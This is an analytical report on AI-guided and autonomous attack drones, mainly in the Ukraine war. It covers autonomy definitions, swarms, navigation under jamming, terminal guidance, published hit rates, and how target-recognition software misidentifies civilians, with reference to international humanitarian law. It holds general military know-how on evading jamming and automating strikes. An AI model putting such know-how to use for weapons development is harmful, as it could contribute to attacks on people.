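# Autonomous and AI-guided attack drone swarms, and the dispute over international rules for them

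## What attack drones, autonomy and swarms are

A one-way attack drone is an unmanned aircraft that carries an explosive and destroys itself when it strikes. Journalists often call it a kamikaze drone. These drones are decades old, but the war in Ukraine has made them one of the most common weapons on the battlefield. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, drones of all kinds now carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. Most still need a pilot with a working radio link or cable. Software that can do part of the pilot's job keeps the drone useful after the enemy has cut that link, which is a large part of the software's military appeal. It also raises the question of which parts of the job should be left to a person.

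### The main kinds of attack drone

First-person-view (FPV) drones are small attack drones, usually quadcopters, that a pilot steers into the target while watching live video from the drone's camera. They carry only a light warhead, commonly a few kilograms or less. Wong Yee Fay's *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, puts their range at a few dozen kilometres. A radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350, the Kyiv Independent reports. Some crews instead steer through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect, but a 50-kilometre spool now costs about $2,500, up from about $300.

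Multicopters have a short range because their rotors use most of their energy to keep them in the air, whereas a wing provides lift as long as the aircraft keeps moving. Some builders therefore attach a cheap wing to an FPV drone. The drone drops the wing near the target and flies the rest of the way as an ordinary quadcopter. Euromaidan Press (2026) estimates that a $500 drone with such a wing can do the work of a $5,000 fixed-wing one. Russian units have also used larger drones to carry small ones part of the way, extending the small drones' reach beyond 25 kilometres, according to the Institute for the Study of War.

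A loitering munition can wait over an area before it strikes. These weapons vary widely in size, range and payload, from models that fit in a soldier's backpack to aircraft that need a truck. Straits Research, a market-research firm, gives average 2026 prices of about $8,000 for a small tactical model and $80,000 for a medium one, though these figures are best read as orders of magnitude.

Ukraine has recently made heavy use of a class of drones that it defines by their range of 30 to 200 kilometres. These drones cost thousands of dollars each, and software helps them home in on targets. One of them, the US-supplied Hornet, costs under $10,000 to produce, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*.

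Long-range one-way attack drones are small aeroplanes for hitting fixed targets far behind the front. The best known is Iran's Shahed-136, which Russia builds as the Geran-2. CSIS's *Shahed-131 and 136* lists its payload as 20 to 50 kilograms, with range estimates of 1,000 to 2,500 kilometres. The smaller Shahed-131 carries 10 to 20 kilograms for 700 to 1,000 kilometres. According to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*, Russian factories have since fitted heavier warheads, weighing nearly 90 kilograms on one version and about 100 on another.

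Analysts usually price a Shahed at $20,000 to $50,000, but the evidence for that range is thin. A British analyst who examined parts of a captured one in 2022 put it closer to $80,000. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes* settles on $35,000, noting that the familiar estimates rest on observations from early in the war, before Russia expanded production and simplified the engine. Ukraine's FP-1 costs a similar amount, about $50,000. President Zelenskyy says an upgraded FP-1 can fly 3,000 kilometres, up from 1,000, and Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s $50,000 drone just did what only $500,000 munitions could* suggests that a smaller warhead may account for some of the gain.

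These categories increasingly overlap. The first Gerans flew a programmed route to fixed coordinates and could not report back. During 2025 Russia began adding cameras and radio modems, which let an operator watch a Geran's video and direct it to circle, observe and change course. A Geran with this equipment is at once a long-range one-way attack drone, a loitering munition and something close to an FPV drone.

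### The functions of an attack

A drone attack involves several jobs: navigating to the area, searching it for possible targets, identifying each object, selecting one to strike, engaging it by steering into it and setting off the warhead, and assessing whether the strike worked. Software can take over any of these jobs while people keep the others, so autonomy describes each function rather than the whole drone.

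The table compares three weapons. It leaves out the last function, assessment, because a one-way drone is destroyed in the strike, so another observer always has to judge the damage.

| Function | FPV drone under manual control | Early Geran | Harpy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate | Pilot | Onboard system, on a programmed route | Onboard system |
| Search | Pilot and crew | No search; planners fixed the location before launch | Onboard seeker |
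| Identify | Pilot and crew | Planners, before launch | Onboard system, from radar signals |
| Select | Pilot or commander | Planners, before launch | Onboard system |
| Engage | Pilot | Onboard system, at fixed coordinates | Onboard system |

A single manually controlled FPV strike takes three to six people, according to CSIS: a pilot for each drone, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to engage. Armies short of trained crews therefore have a reason to automate some of this work, even without the threat of jamming.

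Identifying a target is different from selecting one, though official definitions sometimes combine the two. For example, software may identify ten vehicles on a screen as tanks while a person selects the one to hit. The software also doesn't have to be in the drone. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue in the same CSIS paper that a command system on the ground that assigns targets to drones should count as part of an autonomous weapon, because the choice of target happens there.

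Harpy, in the last column of the table, is an Israeli loitering munition for destroying air-defence radars. A crew launches it from a canister on land or on a ship and, according to its maker, IAI, needs no prior intelligence on where the target is. The drone flies over the area until its seeker detects a radar's transmissions, then attacks the source. In its sales brochure *HARPY* (2025), IAI calls it a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system". IAI also claims over 40 years of operational experience with Harpy, which would put it in service by 1985, though other accounts place its production in the late 1980s. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an article on the American law and policy site Just Security, dates the capability to the early 1990s. On any of these dates, a weapon that found and attacked its own targets was in use well before modern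 image-recognition software.

Harpy is a limited precedent because it targets radars, which must transmit to work. Their signals have measurable features, so a seeker can pick them out without interpreting an image. A seeker can't identify tanks and trucks this way. The newer Mini Harpy adds a daylight and infrared camera to the radar seeker, and IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) claims that it can automatically search for and engage stationary and moving targets of all types. If this is right, the software must sometimes recognise a target by its appearance, which is much harder.

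### Approval, veto and no involvement

The most widely quoted classification of human involvement comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). The classification depends on what the operator does, and very little on how sophisticated the technology is.

A weapon is *semi-autonomous* if a person approves each strike. Software may find, track and rank possible targets and steer the weapon in the last stretch of flight (terminal guidance), as long as an operator decides which target to attack. Academic writers say the human is "in the loop".

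A weapon may instead select and engage targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. Writers call this "on the loop," and the Pentagon calls it *operator-supervised*. The operator's ability to intervene depends on how well they can see what is happening and how much time they have to react. The directive therefore requires that operators be able to end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

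When no person is involved after a weapon is activated, the human is "out of the loop". The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* treats this phrase as equivalent to "full autonomy".

Under the directive, a supervised weapon is a kind of autonomous weapon, because it can select and engage targets with no further input once an operator has activated it. *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, a paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), has much the same definition, describing autonomous weapons as those that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. Governments have not agreed on an international definition, and the Geneva negotiators have a draft of their own.

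Under the Pentagon's definitions, whether a drone is autonomous depends on whether a person picked the particular target, not on whether anyone can contact the drone after launch. Nobody could redirect an early Geran in flight, but people had chosen its exact destination, so it was semi-autonomous at most. Nobody needs to redirect a Harpy either, but its crew chooses only a type of target and an area, and the weapon finds the particular radar. The two aircraft are related. According to CSIS, Iranian engineers produced the Shahed-131 by copying Harpy and adding satellite navigation. Drones with much the same airframe can therefore be classified differently.

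The US Department of Defense also allows an operator to select a "specific target group", such as one formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class, such as every tank of a given model. Just Security describes a case in which this distinction is hard to apply. A brigade sends a group of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. The commander approved an attack on a formation that no longer exists, and the directive does not specify whether the drones may now hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to it.

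The same weapon can also move between these categories. IAI sells the Mini Harpy with both a fully autonomous mode and one that keeps a person in the loop. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target. So a description of what a drone can do is weak evidence of how a unit has used it.

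Some writers also mean more by "full autonomy" than the Pentagon does. Bondar and Mande define genuine autonomy as a drone's ability to receive a goal, plan its own route, navigate without GPS, find the target and choose how to strike it. They write that nobody has fielded a drone that does all of this, although in the same paper they describe Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems. Harpy arguably met the Pentagon's less demanding test decades ago. That test may change, since a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days.

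### Three things that people call a swarm

News reports and even specialist references use "swarm" for at least three different things. One useful way to tell them apart is by what happens when defenders shoot one drone down.

In a mass launch on programmed routes, the other drones keep flying their routes when one is lost, and the lost drone's target escapes unless planners had sent a spare. CSIS calls the Shahed-131s that struck Saudi oil facilities in 2019 "swarms". It also describes how Iran has since sent thousands of drones along programmed paths to overwhelm air defences. Such an attack relies on numbers and needs no communication between the drones.

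When one operator controls several drones and one is lost, the operator has to notice and send another. One person can manage several drones because software handles the flying and the operator only assigns tasks. Anduril advertises teams of drones under a single human operator and says the drones also coordinate with one another, so a product can fit more than one meaning of "swarm".

A swarm, in the strict sense, is a group of drones that exchange information and adjust their behaviour to one another without a pilot for each. They can close a gap in the group without waiting for instructions. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, describes swarm robotics as a decentralised system in which each robot senses its own surroundings, follows simple rules stored in its own processor and responds to its neighbours. The group has no central controller whose loss would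 stop it. A person may still give the group its task or approve its targets.

A radio network between drones is not enough to make them a swarm, because it does not by itself let them divide up the work. Since the summer of 2025, according to CSIS, Russia has fitted Geran drones with modems that turn each one into a relay for its neighbours, so the signal can take another path when one relay drops out. The network mostly carries video back to operators and their commands out to the drones.

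The difference between a mass launch and a true swarm matters for human control as well as for air defence. Planners can examine every aim point before a mass launch, but the drones in a true swarm may divide up destinations among themselves during the flight. If they also select targets, people may not know beforehand which drone will strike what. *The Advent of Robotic Swarms Will Further Complicate Multilateral Negotiations* (2020), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, warns that swarms would strain both traditional military command and the already disputed idea of meaningful human control.

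### The legal terms

Three rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, recur throughout the debate. *Distinction* requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. *Precautions* require those who plan and carry out attacks to do what is feasible to verify their targets and to avoid or minimise civilian harm, which includes calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

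The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. The parties took up lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in 2013 and in 2016 created the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which discusses them in Geneva, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

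## How a drone navigates and reaches its target after it loses its pilot

An ordinary FPV drone depends on a two-way radio link that carries the pilot's commands to the drone and the camera's picture back. A jammer can drown out either signal with noise on the same frequency. A pilot who loses the picture can't see where the drone is going, and a basic drone has no other way to steer once the commands stop arriving. Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, explains that the cheap models Ukrainian forces flew had no compass, satellite receiver or inertial navigation system. Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served on a Ukrainian FPV team for six months in 2024 and 2025. Enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31 percent of the team's sorties.

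A long-range one-way attack drone relies less on a pilot and more on satellites. It uses satellite signals to find its position, compares that position with a programmed route, and corrects its course. Jamming blocks the signals, so the drone can no longer find its position this way. Spoofing, which broadcasts false satellite signals, can be worse because the drone keeps correcting its course towards the wrong place.

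### Where in the flight the signal fails

An FPV drone often loses its link close to the target because Russian units put portable jammers around valuable equipment. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 paper based on dozens of interviews, puts the radius of the jammed area at roughly 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 60 km/h covers that distance in 12 to 18 seconds. Steering matters most in those seconds, because a pilot cannot correct an error made in the last few metres.

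Hills and buildings also block the signal as the drone descends, since the pilot may be 10 kilometres away. Jajcay describes pilots pointing the drone at the target and hoping momentum would carry it in, which is too imprecise to hit a doorway. Even a working link can be slow. CSIS reports delays of two to three seconds, during which a drone at 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 metres.

Long-range drones encounter jamming much earlier. According to CSIS, those flying into Russia must cross a 60-kilometre-wide strip of electronic-warfare systems along the border. At 180 km/h, the crossing takes 20 minutes.

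Jamming also affects guided rockets. Ukraine's armed forces gave RUSI, a London defence institute, figures for GMLRS, an American rocket guided by satellite and inertial navigation. The share of successful hits fell from nearly 70 percent in 2022 to around 30 percent in 2023 and 2024, and often to about 8 percent in 2025, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. Russian air defences also got better at interception over those years, so the figures do not measure jamming alone.

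A better satellite-navigation receiver can evidently restore some of the accuracy lost to jamming, without any AI. Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) reports that researchers credit the bombs' improved accuracy to modernised satellite-navigation equipment.

### Navigating without satellites

The oldest substitute is inertial sensing. Accelerometers measure changes in speed, and gyroscopes measure rotation. A computer adds up these changes from a known starting point to estimate the drone's position, speed and direction. This requires no outside signal, so jamming, darkness and fog don't affect the estimate.

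The computer adds up the sensors' errors along with the real movements, so its estimate of the drone's position drifts. If an accelerometer is wrong by a constant amount *b*, the error in the estimated position after *t* seconds is about ½*bt*². If *b* is 0.01 metres per second squared, around a thousandth of the pull of gravity, the estimate is off by 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten. Better sensors slow this drift but do not stop it. With the sensor in this example, a drone could cross the area covered by a small jammer and be only a metre or two off, but it would be several kilometres off course after crossing a 60-kilometre jammed strip.

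A camera can slow the drift. In *visual odometry*, software tracks distinct points on the ground from one frame to the next to work out how far the drone has moved. Errors still accumulate because each estimate builds on the last. The method also needs visible detail on the ground. Skydio, an American maker of reconnaissance drones, told CSIS that its system at first worked only below 30 metres because it could detect too few usable features from higher up. The company later extended the limit to 300 metres.

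Comparing the camera's picture with a stored map can eliminate the accumulated error, because it gives the drone's position on the Earth rather than its distance from the last estimate. The method needs only a downward-facing camera and publicly available satellite images, according to *Hierarchical Image Matching for UAV Absolute Visual Localization* (2025). *SWA-PF* (2025), another paper on locating drones without satellite navigation, describes two ways to compare them. Template matching compares the picture with the map pixel by pixel to find the best fit. Feature matching picks out distinctive points, such as a road junction or the corner of a roof, and finds the same points on the map. With either method, inertial sensing narrows down the part of the map to search, and each successful match resets the drift.

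An industry representative told CSIS that some Ukrainian long-range drones navigate by comparing sensor images with stored satellite and terrain data. Their routes usually have more than 1,000 waypoints. Ukrainian officials declined to discuss the technology, so this account comes largely from that one interview.

Map matching fails when the camera image and the map have too little in common. An ordinary camera is of little use at night, and cloud or fog can hide the ground. Open water and uniform fields have almost no features to match, and a repetitive street pattern may produce a good match in the wrong place. Snow, harvests and shelling change the ground after the satellite has photographed it. One alternative is to match the shape of the land instead of its appearance. *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (2025) describes a system that navigated over kilometres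 with the help of terrain heights and was a winner in a competition run by SPRIN-D, Germany's federal innovation agency. The shape of hills stays the same in winter and summer, but flat country would give such a system little to match.

All of these methods bring a drone to a set of coordinates, which may be enough to hit a refinery but not a truck that has driven away. Even against fixed targets, Ukrainian crews have kept a person involved at the end of the flight. The Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range drone, could fly parts of its route autonomously when CSIS studied it, but its final approach was mainly manual. Officials would not say how the operators stayed in contact with it. On an FPV drone with terminal guidance, the pilot instead flies most of the way and software finishes the attack.

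### Following a target that the pilot has marked

Terminal guidance software on an FPV drone uses the video from the drone's camera and a mark the pilot places on one object in the picture. It continuously issues steering commands that keep the drone heading for that object.

The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company whose guidance module costs around $50 to $100, demonstrated the process to CSIS. The pilot found a moving truck in the video and flipped a switch, and a red square appeared around the truck. One algorithm then followed the truck while another flew the drone, and a neural network kept refining the truck's outline.

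This works against a small jammer because the pilot can mark the target from outside the jammer's range, so the drone no longer needs the link by the time it fails. According to CSIS, such systems recognise targets from about 1 kilometre away on average in combat and up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions, well beyond a 300-metre jamming zone. A longer-range jammer can still defeat the method by cutting the link before the pilot has found a target. Some systems can then hold the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area, but the pilot has to find the target afterwards.

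A basic tracker follows an object's appearance without needing to identify it. It can lose a vehicle that drives behind trees or into smoke, or switch to a similar one that passes close by. A daylight camera is useless in the dark, and fog hampers infrared cameras too. If the pilot has marked a decoy or a civilian car, the tracker will follow it. Software that recognises types of object can help with some of these problems, but it makes errors of its own.

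Makers say their products are very precise. ZIR System, another Ukrainian company, claims an accuracy of roughly 90 centimetres and says its software can hit targets moving at up to 64 km/h. CSIS is more cautious about the technology in general. Operators told it to expect a drone to hit within a "reasonable impact radius", meaning it will probably strike a tank but not necessarily the tank's weakest point.

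Marking a target from farther away also leaves more time between the human decision and the strike. A drone at 60 km/h takes a minute to fly one kilometre. If jamming cuts the link during that minute, nobody can call off the attack if a civilian car pulls up beside the targeted truck. Under the Pentagon's definitions, the drone is still semi-autonomous because a person chose the target.

The technology was rare until recently. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS paper, estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 (Breaking Defense, 2025). In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, Axe (2026) writes that large-scale use of AI guidance began in 2025 on FPV drones and in 2026 on medium-range fixed-wing drones.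 Axe thinks the jamming problem Jajcay described is largely solved.

Other accounts from 2026 agree that the software is in use but give it a more limited role. An analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment told 24 Канал (*Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок*, 2026) that drones can now complete an attack after jamming cuts off the operator. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) reports that pilots still fly the drones by hand until the last stretch. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) found that front-line AI mostly does narrow jobs such as terminal guidance, route correction and target tracking, while people keep control of lethal decisions.

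### Keeping the pilot on a cable

Fibre-optic control solves the same problem without replacing the pilot. The drone unreels a glass fibre about as thin as a hair, which carries commands to the drone and video back to the pilot, so there is no radio signal to jam. The fibre also works inside buildings and tunnels, where a radio-controlled drone would lose contact.

*Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army Research Centre based on 38 interviews, traces the first documented use of fibre-optic drones in the war to Russian forces in March 2024. Ukrainian forces copied them about a week later, though a participant from a Ukrainian company told Molloy that it had already built one in 2022, when 500 metres of cable cost $1,000. In January 2026 these drones typically had a range of 15 to 25 kilometres. Molloy cites later reports of 40 to 50 kilometres, and of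 Russian efforts to reach 65.

A heavy spool of fibre-optic cable leaves less capacity for explosives and makes the drone less agile. In woodland the cable can catch on branches, so pilots have to fly slowly, and Ukrainian soldiers in Russia's Kursk region shot down some of these slow drones with shotguns. Jajcay adds that the drone can't easily circle a target or double back without tangling the cable, and that several pilots resisted using the system for such reasons. In mid-2025 a drone with 10 kilometres of cable cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled one of similar range, and the price of long spools has since risen sharply.

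Most Ukrainian and Russian drones fly without a fibre-optic cable. StrategyPage's *Ukrainian Attack Drones Outclass Russian Models* puts the fibre-guided share at 32 percent for Ukraine and 24 percent for Russia. These are rough figures, but cable-free drones would be the majority even if they are well off. Kostiuk and colleagues' claim that fibre-optic drones made the electronic-warfare race obsolete therefore seems too strong, given how many drones still use radio.

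A fibre-optic cable preserves human control better than terminal guidance does, because the pilot can see the target and turn the drone away until the last moment, as long as the fibre holds. But every drone still needs its own skilled pilot, so the cable does not ease a shortage of pilots.

### How much terminal guidance can change the odds

A mission succeeds only if every stage succeeds. Its probability of success is therefore the product of the stage probabilities, each calculated only for the drones that completed the previous stage.

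In Jajcay's records, enemy jamming stopped 31 of every 100 sorties, and friendly jamming and interference from other drones stopped about 6 more. In 43 sorties the drone hit its target and exploded, and in about 10 it hit but the warhead failed. If these categories do not overlap, drones reached their targets in about 53 sorties, and in the remaining 10 or so they presumably crashed, missed or ran out of battery.

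The first column of figures in the table comes from those records. The second shows what the figures would be if terminal guidance raised a drone's chance of surviving interference with the link from 63 to 90 percent and changed nothing else.

| Stage | Pilot by radio | With terminal guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Drone survives jamming and interference | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Drone then reaches the target | 0.84 | 0.84 |
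| Warhead then explodes | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Whole mission | 0.43 | 0.61 |

The success rate rises from 43 to 61 percent. Software that defeated jamming completely would raise it only to 68 percent, because some drones would still miss and some warheads would still fail. If the first figure stayed at 0.90 but the software steered better than the pilots and raised the second to 0.95, the success rate would be 69 percent. No guidance system could raise this team's success rate above 81 percent without more reliable warheads.

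The gain from guidance software therefore depends on how often drones previously failed in the last stretch of flight. Even perfect guidance would have less than doubled the number of successful strikes by Jajcay's team. A poorly trained team under heavy jamming might gain far more. Success rates can rise fivefold, from 15 to 75 percent, only if the stages that software improves previously had a combined success rate of 20 percent or less.

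The calculation leaves out missions that never launched, so it overstates how often both kinds of drone succeed. When Jajcay included missions that the team had to decline because of weather, faults or jamming, the team's success rate dropped to between 20 and 30 percent. About a quarter of its drones had faults that kept them from taking off. Terminal guidance might have let the team accept some of the missions that jamming ruled out, but it would not have helped with faults or bad weather.

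### Published hit rates

CSIS makes the best-known claim for the software, reporting that it raises the success rate from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. The table shows this alongside the figures for manual control.

| Control in the last stretch | Success rate | Who supplied the figure, and how | Do they sell the product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot by radio | 43% of sorties flown | Jajcay, from one team's records over six months | No |
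| Pilot by radio | 10–15% for most missions; 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | Front-line operators, in interviews with CSIS | No |
| Software | 70–80%, against 10–20% without it | Military organisations and companies, in interviews with CSIS | Some of them do |

CSIS notes that several interviewees from different organisations agreed on the 70 to 80 percent figure. Their agreement is some evidence for it, especially as some of them were in the military and had no product to sell, but people in a small industry may be repeating the same number to one another. None of these figures comes from a trial that flew both kinds of drone against the same targets under the same jamming. When AI-guided drones were scarce, units may well have kept them for their better crews or easier targets, which would make the software look more effective than it was.

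How much the software improves results also depends on how often manual drones succeed. CSIS says that drones with the software are "three to four times more likely to succeed", which fits its figures only if manual drones succeed 20 percent of the time. If they succeed 10 percent of the time, the gain would be seven- or eightfold. If they succeed 43 percent of the time, as Jajcay recorded, it would be less than twofold. The software probably helps a good deal where jamming is local and the pilots are inexperienced, but the evidence doesn't support a single multiplier for all units.

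By mid-2024, Russia claimed a 77.7 percent hit rate for its Lancet loitering munition, according to *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, a US Army War College publication. This is a government's wartime claim about its own weapon, and an overall hit rate cannot show how much of the success was due to software.

The main difficulty for long-range drones is often getting past air defences, and better terminal guidance doesn't help those shot down on the way. RUSI research reported by Militarnyi found that only around 10 percent of strike drones reach their targets after penetrating Russian air defences.

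A drone may also hit its target without disabling it. Data from Ukrainian special operators, reported in a Small Wars Journal article (2026), indicate that it takes 10 to 15 FPV quadcopters on average to disable or destroy one of the heavily modified armoured vehicles that Russia uses in assaults. According to CSIS, units with autonomous navigation can often achieve their objective with one or two drones instead of eight or nine. That is plausible for a truck, but much less so for a vehicle covered in metal screens.

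## How onboard software recognises a target, and how it errs

A basic tracker only has to follow the part of the picture a pilot has marked. Software that suggests or selects targets also has to sort what the camera shows into categories such as tank, truck and person. Developers mostly use an image-recognition network for this. They tune the network's millions of adjustable numbers on example pictures instead of writing rules for what a tank looks like.

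### From labelled pictures to a confidence score

In each training picture, someone has drawn a box around every object of interest and named its type. KIIT-MiTA, a small public collection, has 1,700 pictures taken from drones and more than 4,100 such labels in seven categories: artillery, missile, radar, multiple rocket launcher, soldier, tank and vehicle. *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (Shuvo, Panth and colleagues, 2026) uses the collection to train a compact network that can run on modest computers.

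During training, the network produces boxes and categories for the objects in a picture. The training program measures how far these are from the labels and slightly changes the network's internal numbers to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the developers stop changing the numbers and give the network new pictures. For each object it detects, the network outputs a box marking the object's location, a category, and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

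A score of 0.9 means a 90 percent chance of being right only if developers have checked the scores against actual results under similar conditions. Errors also arise when a target fits none of the categories in the training data. The KIIT-MiTA dataset has no category for ambulances, civilians or surrendering soldiers, so a network trained only on it can either put them in one of the dataset's seven categories or miss them.

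### What the threshold trades off

The software ignores detections that score below a threshold set by its developers or users. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect on aerial pictures of cars. With a low threshold, the detector marked more things that were not cars, and with a high one it missed more cars. The best threshold differed between datasets in no consistent way, so a threshold tuned in one place may be wrong for another.

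There is a trade-off between *precision*, the share of detections that are correct, and *recall*, the share of real objects that the detector finds. On a black-and-white version of the KIIT-MiTA dataset, the network that Shuvo and colleagues trained had a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.67, so about a quarter of its detections were wrong and it missed a third of the labelled objects.

Which error matters more depends on whether an operator reviews the software's detections before a strike. If the software only flags possible targets for an operator, who can reject false alarms, a low threshold may be acceptable, although operators sometimes trust such alerts too readily. If the drone strikes whatever passes the threshold, a false alarm means an attack on the wrong object.

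Researchers usually condense a detector's performance at all thresholds into one figure, *average precision*, which is 100 percent for a perfect detector. They count a detection as correct only if its box overlaps the labelled box enough, commonly if the area the boxes share is at least half of the area they cover together. An average precision of 60 percent doesn't mean that 60 percent of detections are right, and scores from different sets of pictures are not directly comparable.

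### Why half the alarms can be wrong

The share of alarms that are false also depends on how many of the objects in view are real targets. Suppose a detector flags 95 percent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2 percent of civilian ones. In an area with 10 military and 490 civilian vehicles, it would flag on average 9.5 military vehicles and 9.8 civilian ones, so about half of its alarms would be wrong.

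If the detector flags a share *r* of *M* military vehicles and a share *f* of *C* civilian ones, the share of its alarms that are wrong is *fC* / (*rM* + *fC*). The table applies this formula to the same detector in different traffic.

| Military vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Military flagged | Civilian flagged | Share of alarms that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 490 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 51% |
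| 10 | 90 | 9.5 | 1.8 | 16% |
| 10 | 10 | 9.5 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 10 | 0 | 9.5 | 0 | 0% |
| 0 | 490 | 0 | 9.8 | 100% |

The last row shows what happens if the military vehicles drive away before the drone arrives. The detector works as well as before, but every vehicle it flags is now civilian.

A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more military vehicles. If it lowered the detection rate to 80 percent and the false-alarm rate to 0.5 percent, the detector would flag 8 military and about 2.5 civilian vehicles in the original traffic. A little under a quarter of its alarms would be wrong, and it would miss two military vehicles. Checking several video frames helps only to a limited extent, because a truck that resembles a military vehicle in one frame will usually resemble one in the next.

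Keeping civilians out of the area protects them far more, and armed forces have mostly relied on this. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians.

A detector may flag a rock or a shed as a target. A test in which every picture contains a target can't measure how often this happens. The collection in *Is There Really a Camouflaged Object?* (2026) therefore combines 9,000 pictures of camouflaged objects with 3,050 of empty scenery and 4,195 of objects that are not camouflaged.

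### An object's type and its legal status

Even when the software labels a target correctly, attacking it may be unlawful. A truck carrying shells is a lawful target, but the same model carrying flour usually isn't, and the two may look identical from above. An abandoned tank generally remains a military objective because the enemy might recover it, but destroying it may bring so little advantage that much less civilian harm would be acceptable than for a tank in use. A soldier who surrenders, or is too badly wounded to defend himself, is *hors de combat* (out of the fight) and legally protected from attack.

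The ICRC distinguishes objects that are military by nature, such as warships, from those that become military objectives only through their use or intended use. It argues that autonomous weapons should attack only targets whose legal status is likely to stay the same between activation and strike. In its view, this makes it difficult, if not impossible, to use them lawfully against people.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that critics expect more than the law requires. In a war between states, it says, recognising a tank is usually enough to establish that it is a lawful target. Some anti-tank weapons might mistake heavy construction vehicles for armour, but the article argues that this makes certain uses unlawful, not the weapon itself. The law protects soldiers who clearly express an intention to surrender,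 and the article says machines can reliably recognise signs such as raised hands. It also says the law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them, so a pilot attacking a trench need not notice everything an infantryman in it would.

The two sides nearly agree about tanks in an area without civilians. The article is less convincing about people. Recognising raised hands is much easier in a clear picture than from a moving drone through smoke. The comparison with a distant pilot may not excuse a one-way drone, because the drone's camera ends up within metres of the person.

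Software can also cause harm by failing to detect someone. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, lists this and misidentification as two main ways that bias in military AI can cause unintended harm. If the software misses a bystander next to a tank, any estimate of civilian harm that relies on it will be too low.

### When the scene differs from the training pictures

Recognition usually gets worse when the pictures differ from those used in training, a problem called *domain shift*. One cause is that networks learn shortcuts, which are features that merely happen to accompany the right answer in the training pictures. *Quantum-Tunnelling Oscillators for Cognitive Modelling and Neural Computation* (2026) describes two networks that classed a fire truck and a truck with a red cabin as military. Some of the training pictures showed tanks and artillery firing with red flames, so the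 networks may have learned to associate red with military vehicles. The dataset was too small to confirm this.

Detectors can perform worse simply because they are used in a different place from where they were trained. Fang and colleagues trained four kinds of detector on aerial pictures from New Zealand or from a mixed public collection, then tested them on cars in Utah. Average precision ranged from 50 to 71 percent, and rose to between 67 and 76 percent after they retrained the detectors on artificial pictures resembling Utah. Making the artificial pictures required real ones of Utah, and an army may not have real pictures of territory it has yet to reach. Three general-purpose detectors, which can search for any object a user names, scored only 9 to 18 percent.

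Detectors have particular difficulty in towns. Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, tested nine combinations of detector and training data on artificial overhead pictures of vehicles. All nine performed worse than their own average in urban scenes, and seven did in industrial ones. The study counted any result more than one percentage point below average as worse, and not all the gaps were large. If real pictures show the same pattern, detectors are weakest where civilian traffic already makes false alarms most common. Adding a few thousand real pictures of the weak scenes partly remedied the problem, improving eight of the nine combinations by up to 13 points, but adding the same number of unrelated pictures often made results worse.

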